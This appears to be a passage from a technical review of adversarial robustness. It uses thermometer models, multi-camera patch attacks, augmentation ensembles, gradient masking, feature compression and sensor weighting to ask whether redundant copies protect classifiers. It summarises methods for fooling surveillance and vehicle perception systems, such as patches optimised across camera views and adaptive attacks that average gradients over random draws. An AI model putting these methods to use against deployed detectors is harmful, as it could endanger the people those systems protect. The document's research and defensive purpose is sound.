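An attacker who tampers with a hundred thermometers one by one needs ten times the total L2 budget to shift their average by a degree as to shift a single thermometer by a degree. But if all hundred sit on one shelf, the attacker can raise every reading by a degree with a small heater under the shelf. The same heater is enough whether the shelf holds one thermometer or a hundred.

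The factor of √n came from adding up the squares of n changes, which measures the attacker's effort only if the attacker has to make each change separately. In a common-mode attack, one manipulation upstream of the copies changes all of them, so the effort is the size of that manipulation and does not depend on n. Suppose the freezer in the cold store has failed and somebody cools the shelf by s degrees to keep the alarm from going off. The alarm then errs exactly as often as it would under a per-copy budget of s, so adding thermometers helps only while s is below μ.

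### Patches that several cameras see

Surveillance systems often film one place with several cameras. Multi-view detectors combine the views by projecting each one onto a shared map of the ground, then look for people on that map. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun and colleagues (2023) asked whether combining views protects against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker wears to mislead a detector. They used Wildtrack, a dataset in which seven cameras film the same pedestrians.

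Older patches, optimised against single-camera detectors, did little harm. Tarchoun and colleagues then optimised new patches against the multi-view detectors. For MVDET, which combines the views with a convolutional network, they merged the gradients from all the views into one patch. For MVDeTr, which uses a transformer, they also scattered the network's attention. MODA, a score that starts at 100% and loses one point for every missed person or false detection per hundred people present, fell by 73.8% for MVDET and by 62.6% for MVDeTr. A patch made for one detector did not work on the other.

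So the seven cameras did protect against an attacker who had not prepared for them. The extra views made the pattern harder to design but no harder to wear, and a pedestrian does not need seven patches to reach seven cameras. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021), an earlier test on the same recordings, each pedestrian had one patch on the front and one on the back, because the cameras face each other. One patch was for four of the cameras and the other was for the remaining three.

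A later attack on MVDeTr worked without using all the cameras. For each point on the ground map, MVDeTr's transformer takes information from a few places, which can lie in any of the seven pictures. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, trained patches that redirect the transformer to themselves or to a second patch, which carries the pattern that disrupts detection. The attack worked even when the two kinds of patch were in different cameras' pictures. Altering 0.1% of the total picture area reduced MODA to zero. That is about the area of three of their 46 by 46 pixel patches, which they placed one to a camera.

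If each camera reported separately and the system took a majority vote, an attacker would have to control four of the seven. MVDeTr lacks that protection because its learned method of combining the views lets one picture influence how the network interprets the others. However, the attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's internal parameters, and Alam and colleagues inserted the patches digitally and tested them on 40 frames.

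Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested patches on three real cameras set 70 centimetres apart in a row, like the forward cameras of a car. Each camera had a separate copy of the same detector. The patches, shown on a screen one to two metres away, were meant to make the detectors see a person, car, traffic light or stop sign that was not there. An existing method, which simulates changes of angle only with two-dimensional distortions of the image, fooled at least one camera in 51% of trials. Their method renders the patch on three-dimensional objects, as the three cameras would see it, and optimises for all three views at once. It fooled at least one camera in 71% of trials and produced 11% more patches that fooled all three.

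Awkward viewing angles greatly weakened the older method. When Răduţoiu and colleagues rendered its "person" patches on a billboard that the cameras saw at random angles, the share that fooled all three fell from 48% to 3%. The new method performed much better on objects included in its training, but was weaker on a T-shirt, which was not included. An attacker who can model the scene in advance therefore overcomes most of the protection that different angles provide.

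Defences have not clearly changed this. Tarchoun and colleagues left them to future work, and nobody seems to have since published a defence tested on MVDET or MVDeTr. For detectors in general, *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) still reports critical limitations in defences against physical patches and textures. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of printed clothes broke several defences in the physical world.

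Attackers have moved from flat patches to whole objects. *SABER* (2025) notes that merging camera views into a single view from above, and using several successive frames, had generally made car detectors more robust to changes in the two-dimensional image. Its attack places a three-dimensional object in the scene, and the object looks consistent from every camera. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) does something similar with a vehicle's paintwork. In *AdvMTO* (2026), a single object appears in the camera images, the laser scanner readings and the earlier frames that the detector remembers. Successive frames are copies in time, and they help only if some date from before the object came into view.

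### Copies made from an attacked input

Many defences make their own copies of an input. In test-time augmentation, a classifier produces cropped, blurred or noisy versions of one image and combines its answers to all of them. If the attacker has already altered the image, the alteration carries over to every version.

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what such copies can achieve. If a system computes Z′ from Z, perhaps with the help of fresh random numbers but without looking at U again, then

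I(U; Z′) ≤ I(U; Z).

The reason is simple. Anyone who has Z can produce Z′ alone, so Z′ can't tell them anything about U that Z did not.

In the thermometer model with a = σ = 1, an attacker who knows everything and has D = 0.25 leaves 0.134 bits in a single reading. If the defender makes a hundred copies of that reading and adds independent noise of variance 1 to each, the copies together contain 0.133 bits. Readings from a hundred real thermometers, attacked with the same total budget, together contain 2.75 bits.

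People can usually still recognise the object in an attacked photograph, so nearly all the information about its label must have survived, and the data processing inequality is not much of an obstacle. The error comes from the classifier, which may well do better on a blurred image or on an average over many versions. Copies can therefore improve the classifier, but the attacker does not have to defeat each one separately, because making the copies, classifying them and combining the answers amounts to one function of one image. If the copies are random, using more of them makes the function's output steadier but barely changes the size of the smallest perturbation that alters it.

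*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a defence that adds random noise inside a network and averages its answers over repeated passes. Under weak attacks, averaging 50 passes was about 8% more accurate than using one. Under strong attacks it was less accurate than using one, probably because most of the passes were now wrong, while a single pass could still be right by luck. The cold-store alarm also did worse with repeated readings than with one once the attacker could shift each reading by more than μ.

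### Why more random passes don't help

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), Däubener and Fischer explained why the number of passes matters so little. They analyzed networks that draw random numbers each time they process an input and average the results over several draws. The attacker computes a perturbation using one set of draws, but the defender classifies with another, so the perturbation points in a slightly wrong direction. This makes the network harder to attack than the same network without randomness.

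How far the attacker must move along that direction depends on the correct class's lead over its rival, how steeply that lead falls in its steepest direction, and the angle between that direction and the attack. Using more draws at classification time shrinks the angle, which helps the attacker. It also makes the average less steep, because the random parts of the slopes cancel, and this helps the defender. The two effects balance, so the expected slope along a fixed direction is the same for an average of a hundred draws as for one draw.

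Their measurements mostly agree. The table shows percent accuracy under attack when the attacker used 100 draws and the defender used 1, 10 or 100.

| Network | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, Bayesian training | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Random weights, mixture training | 44.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Random noise on the input | 40.6 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
| Random dropping of units | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

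Only the second network gained noticeably, and its accuracy on clean images rose by more, from 79% to 86%. But giving the attacker more draws lowered the accuracy of every model tested, because more draws give a better estimate of the right direction.

### How many augmented views are enough

A recent defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, seems at first to contradict this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, let the image and text parts of the model correct each other, and then combine the answers for up to 32 random variations of the image. Views that disagree with the rest get less weight. On photographs of textures, with an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255, accuracy depended on the number of views as follows:

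| Views | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 10.3 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.3 |

The levelling-off is to be expected when all the copies come from one attacked image. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison between 16 and 32 views with different random choices, and the averages differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Going from 8 to 32 views only slowed the system, from 0.09 to 0.23 seconds per image.

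The jump from one view to four is harder to interpret. The classifier may be better, since outvoting a few odd views helps even if the extra views add no information. The attack may also be weaker, because the attacker in this test followed the gradient for the random views the system drew, while the system classified with new ones.

Liu and colleagues also ran a stronger attack that averages the gradient over four random draws at each step. They used models tuned on 16 images per class, and the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1 level. Accuracy on the texture photographs was 57.6% under the ordinary attack and 19.3% under the stronger one. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, it was 92.0% and 60.4%. They argue that the defence is genuine because it still beat a rival method under the stronger attack. That shows it is better than the rival, but the 47% in the table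 is probably much too high, because they measured it with the ordinary attack, at a limit four times as large. How much of the jump would remain under a stronger attack is unknown.

### Several resolutions of one image

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) extended the idea of copies by imitating the constant small movements of human eyes, which give the brain many slightly different views of an object. They turned each 32 by 32 pixel image into four versions with resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, added random noise, shifts and colour changes, and trained a network to classify all four at once. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers using a rule called CrossMax, which keeps one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

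They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Without training on adversarial examples, they came close to the best results for CIFAR-10 and exceeded them for CIFAR-100.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the network from the published code and attacked it again. They found gradient masking, meaning that the gradient no longer points toward nearby adversarial examples. An attack that follows the gradient then fails even though the adversarial examples still exist, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains. The random copies made the gradient noisy, and CrossMax made it misleading. To get around both problems, Zhang and colleagues averaged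 the gradient over many random draws and designed the perturbation against a version of the network that simply averages the layers' predictions. From the third row of the table on, each row adds a step to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test suite (AutoAttack) | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
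| Designed against the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More draws and a different objective | 11.3 | 13.8 |

These figures correct an earlier version of the same evaluation, in which a bug let perturbations exceed the size limit. Fort (2025), who discovered the bug, reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some perturbations reached 20 times the limit. He argues that the defence keeps non-trivial robustness when the attack respects the limit. The corrected results of 11% and 14% support him to the extent that they are above zero, where undefended networks usually end up, but they are far below the original claims.

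The coarse versions offer little protection under a per-pixel limit. If the system makes the 4 by 4 version by averaging, each of its pixels is the mean of a block of 64 original pixels. Moving each original pixel up or down by 8 steps at random moves that mean by only about 1 step, but moving them all up by 8 steps moves it by 8. The coarse copies thus rule out perturbations that look like noise and leave the attacker free to use smooth patches of light and colour. This may be why attacks on the network often produced recognisable features of the wrong class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had taken as a sign of robustness.

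### Copies that share their noise

Copies can also fail to be separate when nobody attacks them. Cameras in one street, for example, all lose contrast in fog. Suppose that the errors of any two copies have correlation c. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance cσ² and a part of its own with variance (1 − c)σ². Averaging shrinks only the second, so the average has error variance

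cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

With c = 0.1, a hundred thermometers have an error variance of 0.109σ², about the same as nine independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to 9.9 independent thermometers, and adding more never raises the equivalent number above ten.

Shared noise makes the system less accurate, but it doesn't make the attacker's work cheaper. Someone who has to tamper with each of a hundred thermometers still needs a total budget of 10 to shift their average by a degree, whatever the correlation between their errors. The cold-store alarm shows the difference. With μ = σ = 1:

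| Thermometers | Error without attack | Total budget r = 5 | Per-copy budget t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, independent errors | 0.13% | 98% | 6.7% |
| 100, correlation 0.1 | 0.12% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 100, independent errors | practically zero | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |

Without an attack, the hundred correlated thermometers are about as good as nine independent ones, and the same is true if the attacker can shift each reading by half a degree. But under the total budget of 5, the nine independent thermometers fail almost every time, because the budget is well beyond their threshold of √9·μ = 3. The hundred have a threshold of 10, with or without shared noise.

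In the opposite case, sensors have independent errors but a single attack can shift them all. For example, a heater under a shelf of thermometers raises every reading at once. Adding thermometers makes the average more accurate when nobody interferes, but it does not make the attack any harder. So an engineer who measures the correlation between sensors in normal operation learns how much accuracy another sensor would add, but very little about security.

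### Does an added copy count?

Whether another copy makes an attack harder depends on where the attacker interferes. Copies count as separate if they branch off before that point. For example, suppose several cameras record a pedestrian, each camera writes a file, and software makes crops of each file. Someone who edits one camera's file alters all the crops of that file but leaves the other cameras' files intact. A pedestrian who wears an adversarial patch interferes before the copies branch off, so all the cameras record the patch. Likewise, ten news articles that repeat one press release are a single copy to anyone who can falsify the release, but ten copies to someone who can only break into one newspaper's website.

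The designer also has to check whether one perturbation would work on several copies, even if the attacker must deliver it to each one. Three cameras that run the same detector have the same weaknesses, so a pattern that fools one may well fool the others. Alam and colleagues found that a single general-purpose patch, used in several places in an image, worked about as well as patches designed for each place. Using different detectors might force the attacker to design a separate patch for each, since the patches of Tarchoun and colleagues did not transfer between MVDET and MVDeTr. This obstacle would last only until someone optimised one patch against both detectors at once.

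## Do trained networks make use of redundancy?

Having a hundred thermometers instead of one makes a system harder to fool only if the system relies on all hundred. The calculations so far used rules chosen in advance, such as the plain average. A neural network learns its own rule from examples, and ordinary training does little to make it use every copy.

In the cold-store example with μ = σ = 1, an alarm that uses 25 thermometers errs 0.00003% of the time when nobody attacks, and one that uses 100 practically never errs. A test on a million clean cases would probably find no mistakes by either. But an attacker with a total budget of 5 can make the first alarm useless, while the second withstands any budget below 10. A test on clean cases would therefore probably not reveal that a network had learned to use only a quarter of its thermometers.

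### The feature compression hypothesis

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, argued that most classifiers are in this position. Under their feature compression hypothesis, a classifier bases its decision on M quantities computed from N inputs, with M much smaller than N. They argue that fragility follows directly from this compression. For example, a typical network for handwritten digits takes in 784 pixel values, but its last layer has only ten outputs.

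Their main theorem concerns a classifier that receives only M random weighted sums of the N inputs. To make an input x pass for c, an example of another class, an attacker only needs to make the M sums match those of c. The attacker can therefore leave alone any part of the difference c − x that doesn't affect the sums. The part that does affect them is the projection of c − x onto a random M-dimensional subspace. On average, each of the N dimensions holds 1/N of the squared length of c − x, so the projection holds M/N of it and is about √(M/N) times as long as c − x.

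Xie and colleagues also let each class example tolerate some noise, up to a distance r. Leaving out small correction terms, the attacks then need these lengths:

- √(M/N)·‖c − x‖ − r to make the compressed classifier output the wrong label
- ‖c − x‖ − r to do the same to a classifier that uses all N inputs.

With N = 10,000, M = 100, r = 1 and a distance of 20 between x and c, the compressed classifier falls to a perturbation of length 1 and the uncompressed one only to a perturbation of length 19. Random noise does much less harm, because only about a hundredth of its squared length lands in the dimensions that count. In the same example, random noise up to a length of about 10 will almost never produce the wrong label. (The guarantee needs a fairly large M, and says little about the ten outputs of a digit classifier.)

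*Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the same work, fully proves a weaker statement for nonlinear classifiers. It shows that the worst tiny perturbation moves the M quantities computed from N inputs at least √(N/M) times as far as a random perturbation of the same length does on average. For 784 pixels and ten outputs, that is a factor of 8.9.

The √(M/N) formula doesn't apply to the plain average, because the average isn't a random combination of the readings. The freezer's two states differ by the same amount in every reading, and the average preserves that difference and discards only the differences between thermometers. The average compresses a hundred readings into one number, yet no rule does better, with or without an attack. If the formula applied, the average would withstand only a tenth of the attack budget that it actually does.

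A random combination of the hundred readings keeps mostly noise. With μ = σ, it is wrong a quarter of the time even without an attack. M random combinations typically do about as well as M separate thermometers, both on clean readings and under attacks with a total budget. So compression by itself does no harm, and performance depends on whether the classifier keeps the directions in which the classes differ.

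The gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations is not evidence of compression either, because the √d gap that Fawzi and colleagues proved holds for every linear classifier with d inputs, including the plain average. Any choice between two classes also depends on one number, the difference between their scores, so even the best possible classifier has M = 1 at its last step.

In the model of Xie and colleagues, compression makes a classifier easier to mislead, but also harder to push into giving no answer. Suppose x lies 0.6 from the nearest example of its own class. A perturbation of length 0.4 can move x outside the range r = 1 that the uncompressed classifier accepts, and that classifier then gives no answer. The compressed classifier keeps the right label for perturbations up to about 0.94 long.

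They used this as a defence. An input nudged into the wrong class still looks nothing like a real example of that class in the numbers the classifier discards. A second system can reconstruct what an input with the assigned label should look like and compare it with the actual input. This detects any perturbation shorter than ‖c − x‖ − r, which is as much as the uncompressed classifier could withstand.

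They tried this on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Software read out ten sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities*, and a microphone recorded them with some background noise. An attack with less than half the amplitude of that noise made DeepSpeech transcribe all ten as the same false sentence. The defence fed each transcript back into the speech software and compared part of the result with the recording. It flagged every attacked recording, but also some clean ones that DeepSpeech had transcribed badly. The comparison was unusually easy because the same software voice produced both the sentences and the reconstructions. The attack was also not designed to evade the check.

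### Copying every pixel

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on the enlarged digits described earlier to test more directly whether networks use redundancy. When each pixel of these digits becomes a b × b block, the total budget needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b.

In the proof, the defender gets this gain by putting an averaging step in front of any classifier for small images, which turns each block back into one pixel. A perturbation of length bε on the large image becomes one of length at most ε on the small image, so the attacker needs a perturbation b times as long. No classifier can gain more than that, because the attacker can enlarge a perturbation along with the image.

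A network trained on the large images could therefore be b times as hard to fool as one trained on the originals if it learned to average. Under ordinary training the networks did not learn this, and those for larger digits were far easier to fool than the network for the original 28 by 28 images, even when measured by the total budget.

A linear classifier illustrates a possible reason. Suppose one pixel has four identical copies, and the classifier should give them a combined weight of 1. It could use weights of 0.25 each, or 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and 0. Both sets give the same score on clean images. To shift the score by 1, an attacker needs a total budget of 2 against the equal weights but only 1.07 against the unequal ones, hardly more than the budget of 1 needed against a single pixel. Gradient descent doesn't even out the weights, because identical inputs produce identical gradients, so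 all four weights change by the same amount. Their random initial differences remain unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks them.

An image of 112 by 112 pixels made from a 28 by 28 original has 12,544 values, but clean images vary in only 784 independent ways. Clean training data therefore contain no information about the other 11,760 directions, and an attacker can use all of them. Deep networks are more complicated than this, but they are trained on the same data.

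Adversarial training does supply that information, because the copies of a pixel disagree in an attacked image. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the networks this way, the budget needed to fool them doubled as the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side and doubled again from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy also dropped suddenly once the budget passed a threshold, as it does for the cold-store alarm. The doubling shows that a network can learn to use redundancy when it is trained on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues also suspect that these networks operate close to the fundamental limit, but the doubling alone doesn't show that, because the budget would also double for networks that reached only half the limit at every size.

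They also compared the 56 by 56 digits with the photographs of CIFAR-10, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs). The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. This fits the idea that redundancy protects against attacks, because every value appears four times in the enlarged digits, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph predict one another less well. But the photographs differ from the digits in many other ways, which could also explain the result.

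### Real photographs at higher resolution

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied input size by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, rather than by copying pixels. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed) and 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures to be matched to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They trained four network designs on each dataset at each size, with each of three kinds of defence and with none, for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they found the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

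This figure fell steadily as the images grew. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, from 0.000667 at 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 pixels. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make in higher dimensions.

A mean per value is close to a per-copy budget, though. A 400-pixel colour image has 480,000 values and a 64-pixel one has 12,288. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total budget, which tells a different story:

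| Images | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | Total budget, 64 pixels | Total budget, 400 pixels | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.6 times |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 times |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |
| Exact copying of pixels | | | | | 6.25 times |

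(A step is 1/255 of the range from black to white, and the total budget counts that range as 1.)

So the attacker needs a somewhat larger total perturbation at high resolution, but a much smaller one than if the extra pixels were copies that the network averaged.

The VegSeed row mixes two networks, because EfficientNet was by far the most robust at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 was the most robust at 400. For ResNet-50 alone, the figure rose from 1.7 to 4.6, a factor of 2.6, which is the same factor as on Food-30. EfficientNet's figure at 64 pixels is almost ten times its figure at 128, so the attack may have worked badly on that network.

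Higher resolution adds detail as well as copies, so the factor of 6.25 is not a prediction for real photographs, but it is roughly a floor for what a careful designer could achieve. The designer can average the 400-pixel images down to 64 pixels and give them to the ResNet-50 trained at that size. By the argument of Shafahi and colleagues, an attacker would then need a total budget of about 11, compared with 4.6 for the ResNet-50 that uses all the pixels. The networks for large images therefore fall well short of what their input allows, even after adversarial training. Averaging does lose some clean accuracy, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found to be usually lower for small images, though their way of shrinking images differs a little from plain averaging.

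The extra detail in larger images may be part of the problem. In the cold store, 25 weak thermometers by the door improved the alarm's clean accuracy but made it easier to fool under a per-copy budget. Fine texture in a photograph could have the same effect. Resolution mattered most for ResynthDB, where the clues to which generator made a picture are presumably faint, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Fooling an undefended ResNet-50 on that dataset took a total budget of 0.29 at 64 pixels and only 0.16 at 400, so the network became less robust even by the measure that favours large images.

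They also checked whether the theory makes this fragility unavoidable. Several proofs that adversarial examples must exist, including one by Shafahi and colleagues, assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and measured its volume. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's widths fell from about 0.45 of the pixel range for images 32 pixels a side to about 0.05 for images 96 pixels a side. Neighbouring pixels become more predictable from one another as resolution rises, so real images fill a smaller share of the space and the proofs stop giving useful bounds. This leaves open whether geometry, the images or the networks cause the fragility. The averaging argument suggests that the networks cause at least part of it.

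### Regression on noisy views

Pixel copies are exact, unlike thermometer readings. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) studies a learner whose inputs are noisy views of a few hidden quantities, which is much closer to the model of the earlier sections. The learner is linear, so it predicts a number y as a weighted sum of m features.

Under attack, the squared error on one example becomes exactly

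(|e| + δ‖β‖)²,

where e is the error without an attack, δ the budget and ‖β‖ the size of the weights. For a total budget, ‖β‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. For a limit on each feature, it is the sum of their absolute values. For the plain average of n thermometers these sizes are 1/√n and 1, which gives the familiar shifts of δ/√n and δ.

In their experiment, 20 hidden factors determined each example's y up to a little noise, and each feature was a noisy mixture of those factors. They fitted the weights to 200 examples and kept adding features well beyond 200, so many sets of weights fitted the data perfectly. They chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also the solution gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

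This choice makes use of redundancy automatically. For identical copies, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, and there are no differences left over from random initialization. As the number of features grew, both the clean error and the error under a total budget kept falling.

Under a per-feature budget, the result depended on how the budget grew with the number of features:

| How the budget grows with m features | Error under a total budget | Error under a per-feature budget |
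|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the typical length of the input, √m | falls | grows in proportion to m |
| In proportion to the typical largest feature, √(log m) | falls | stays about the same |

The rule in the first row lets the attacker move each feature further just because there are more of them, which may look odd for a per-feature limit. It is easy to adopt by accident. Many studies rescale their inputs to keep the length of the whole vector constant as features are added, but leave δ fixed. Each feature then shrinks by a factor of √m while the permitted change to it stays the same.

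Ribeiro and Schön illustrate this with features that are all noisy copies of y. With thermometers, their setup amounts to dividing each of m readings by √m while still letting the attacker move each one by δ. If δ = 0.1, the attacker can move each of a hundred thermometers by 1 degree on the original scale, and each of ten thousand by 10 degrees. The clean error falls as 1/m, while the error under attack grows in proportion to m. They think there is a similar mismatch between the scale of the inputs and the size of the attack hidden in several influential arguments that high dimension causes fragility, including that of Goodfellow and colleagues. Goodfellow's argument holds if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. When the learner averages n noisy copies, the weights shrink as 1/n and the shift of the output stays constant.

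Training can repair some of the damage, depending on the method. Under the unfavourable scaling, a penalty on absolute weights (the lasso) and adversarial training with a per-feature budget both stopped the sum of absolute weights from growing, and the models' error under attack no longer grew without limit. A penalty on squared weights (ridge regression) didn't stop the sum from growing, however strong the penalty.

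Neither of these gives the learner a reason to use many copies, however. Positive weights that add up to 1 have the same sum of absolute values whether they are spread over a hundred identical thermometers or sit on one, so putting all the weight on one thermometer is just as safe under a per-copy budget. But an attacker with a total budget of 1 can then shift the estimate by a whole degree, rather than the tenth of a degree possible when the weight is spread evenly over all hundred. Defending against a per-copy budget can therefore leave the learner without the protection that many copies offer against a total budget.

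### Concentration inside the network

The feature compression claim concerned how a classifier treats its input, while later work looks at redundancy among a network's own weights and neurons. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that are easy to shrink because their output depends mostly on a few neurons or directions, so engineers can delete the rest. Earlier studies had reached conflicting results about whether such networks are more or less robust.

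Their explanation starts from the factors by which a layer stretches its input in different directions (its singular values). Suppose the squares of these factors add up to 100. If a hundred directions contribute equally, each stretches a perturbation by a factor of 1. If only four contribute equally, an attacker can amplify a perturbation fivefold by pointing it along any of them. They use this to derive an upper limit on how much a network can amplify a perturbation. In a small network, the limit correlated at 0.95 with the accuracy lost to attacks.

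The plain average is still the best rule even though it concentrates everything on one direction, because the signal lies along that same direction and the rule stretches signal and attack equally. A real network may not stretch them equally. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an increasing penalty that favoured few directions, while keeping the overall size of the weights constant. Its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations lined up more and more with the strongest directions and grew relative to the image inside the network, so the concentration amplified the attack more than the signal.

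The same loss of robustness appeared in larger image networks and transformers, and after adversarial training. It also carried over when a trained network was reused for a new task. Concentration made it easier to find one perturbation that works on many different images, but scaling up the weights alone did not.

Deleting filters from adversarially trained networks hurt the concentrated network less than the ordinary one, as intended. But at every level of deletion, the concentrated network was less accurate than the intact ordinary network on both clean and attacked images. Penalising unequal sizes among the strongest filters made the network rely on them more evenly, which helped. This resembles the example of ten thermometers, one far more precise than the rest, where nearly equal weights did best under a total budget.

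The evidence that compression helps the attacker is weaker for image files. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026), attacks on images already compressed in a format such as JPEG did more harm than attacks on the originals. The paper describes the budgets as identical, but its list of default settings gives some of the attacks on compressed images twice the budget of their ordinary counterparts.

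### Sharing neurons between features

A network can also use its spare capacity to represent more features. A feature is a property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge, that the network represents as a direction in the activity of its neurons. Because most features are absent from most inputs, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, but their directions then overlap, so each feature slightly activates others. This is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose small effects on the targeted feature add up. These effects rarely add up in random inputs, so a network trained on clean data learns to ignore them.

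They tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and then tries to reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them the network stored, and the more vulnerable it generally became to perturbations a tenth the length of the input. The one marked exception was that vulnerability dropped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features overlap as well as how many the network stores.

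Adversarial training, in turn, made the toy networks represent fewer features. In one example that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the features overlapped about half as much on average as in the ordinary network. A network that represents fewer features has more neurons for each one, which is a kind of redundancy. Having fewer features may also be one reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

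The evidence from a real network is weaker, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a trained image classifier, or even measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis instead took versions of ResNet-18 that others had adversarially trained to different degrees, and fitted a second network to each one to break its activity down into separate features. The second network reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately, as one would expect if they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but another possibility is that robust classifiers ignore fine texture, so their activity may be less varied and easier to reconstruct, however much their features overlap.

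## Multi-view and multi-sensor systems under attack

Most of the thermometers in the earlier examples were equally accurate. A self-driving car combines cameras, radar and a laser scanner, which measure different things with different accuracy. Engineers usually give the more accurate sensors more weight, and that weighting made the cold-store alarm with one very precise thermometer easy to fool.

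### Why the best sensor is the cheapest target

Suppose a system estimates a temperature as a weighted average of its sensors' readings, with positive weights w_1, …, w_n that add up to 1. An attacker with a total budget r does best by changing each reading in proportion to its weight. This moves the estimate by r‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If sensor i has error variance σ_i² and the attacker has to act without knowing the sensors' errors, the worst mean squared error is

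Σw_i²σ_i² + r²Σw_i² = Σw_i²(σ_i² + r²).

The attack thus does as much harm as extra noise of variance r² on every sensor. Under attack, the best weights are proportional to 1/(σ_i² + r²) instead of 1/σ_i², which makes them more even.

Take five sensors, one with σ = 0.1 and four with σ = 1, and a budget of r = 0.5:

| Weights | Weight on the precise sensor | Error without attack | Worst error under attack |
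|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/σ_i² (best without attack) | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.241 |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.210 |
| Proportional to 1/(σ_i² + r²) (best under attack) | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.142 |

Of the three sets of weights, the one that works best on clean readings is the worst under attack. It puts 96% of the weight on one sensor, so an attacker can shift the estimate by a degree with a total budget of 1.04, barely more than the 1 needed against a single thermometer. With equal weights, the same shift requires a budget of 2.24.

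Without an attack, the robust weights' error is nearly six times the lowest possible. They are hardly worth using for small budgets, since at r = 0.1 they improve on the standard weights by only 2%. Equal weights start to outperform the standard ones at about r = 0.46.

If the attacker has a per-copy budget, they can shift every weighted average with positive weights that add up to 1 by the same amount, as in the regression example, so the standard weights remain the best. But if the attacker controls one sensor and can move its reading by up to T, the largest possible shift is T times the largest weight. In this example, equal weights become the best once T reaches about 1, even though one sensor is ten times as precise as the others.

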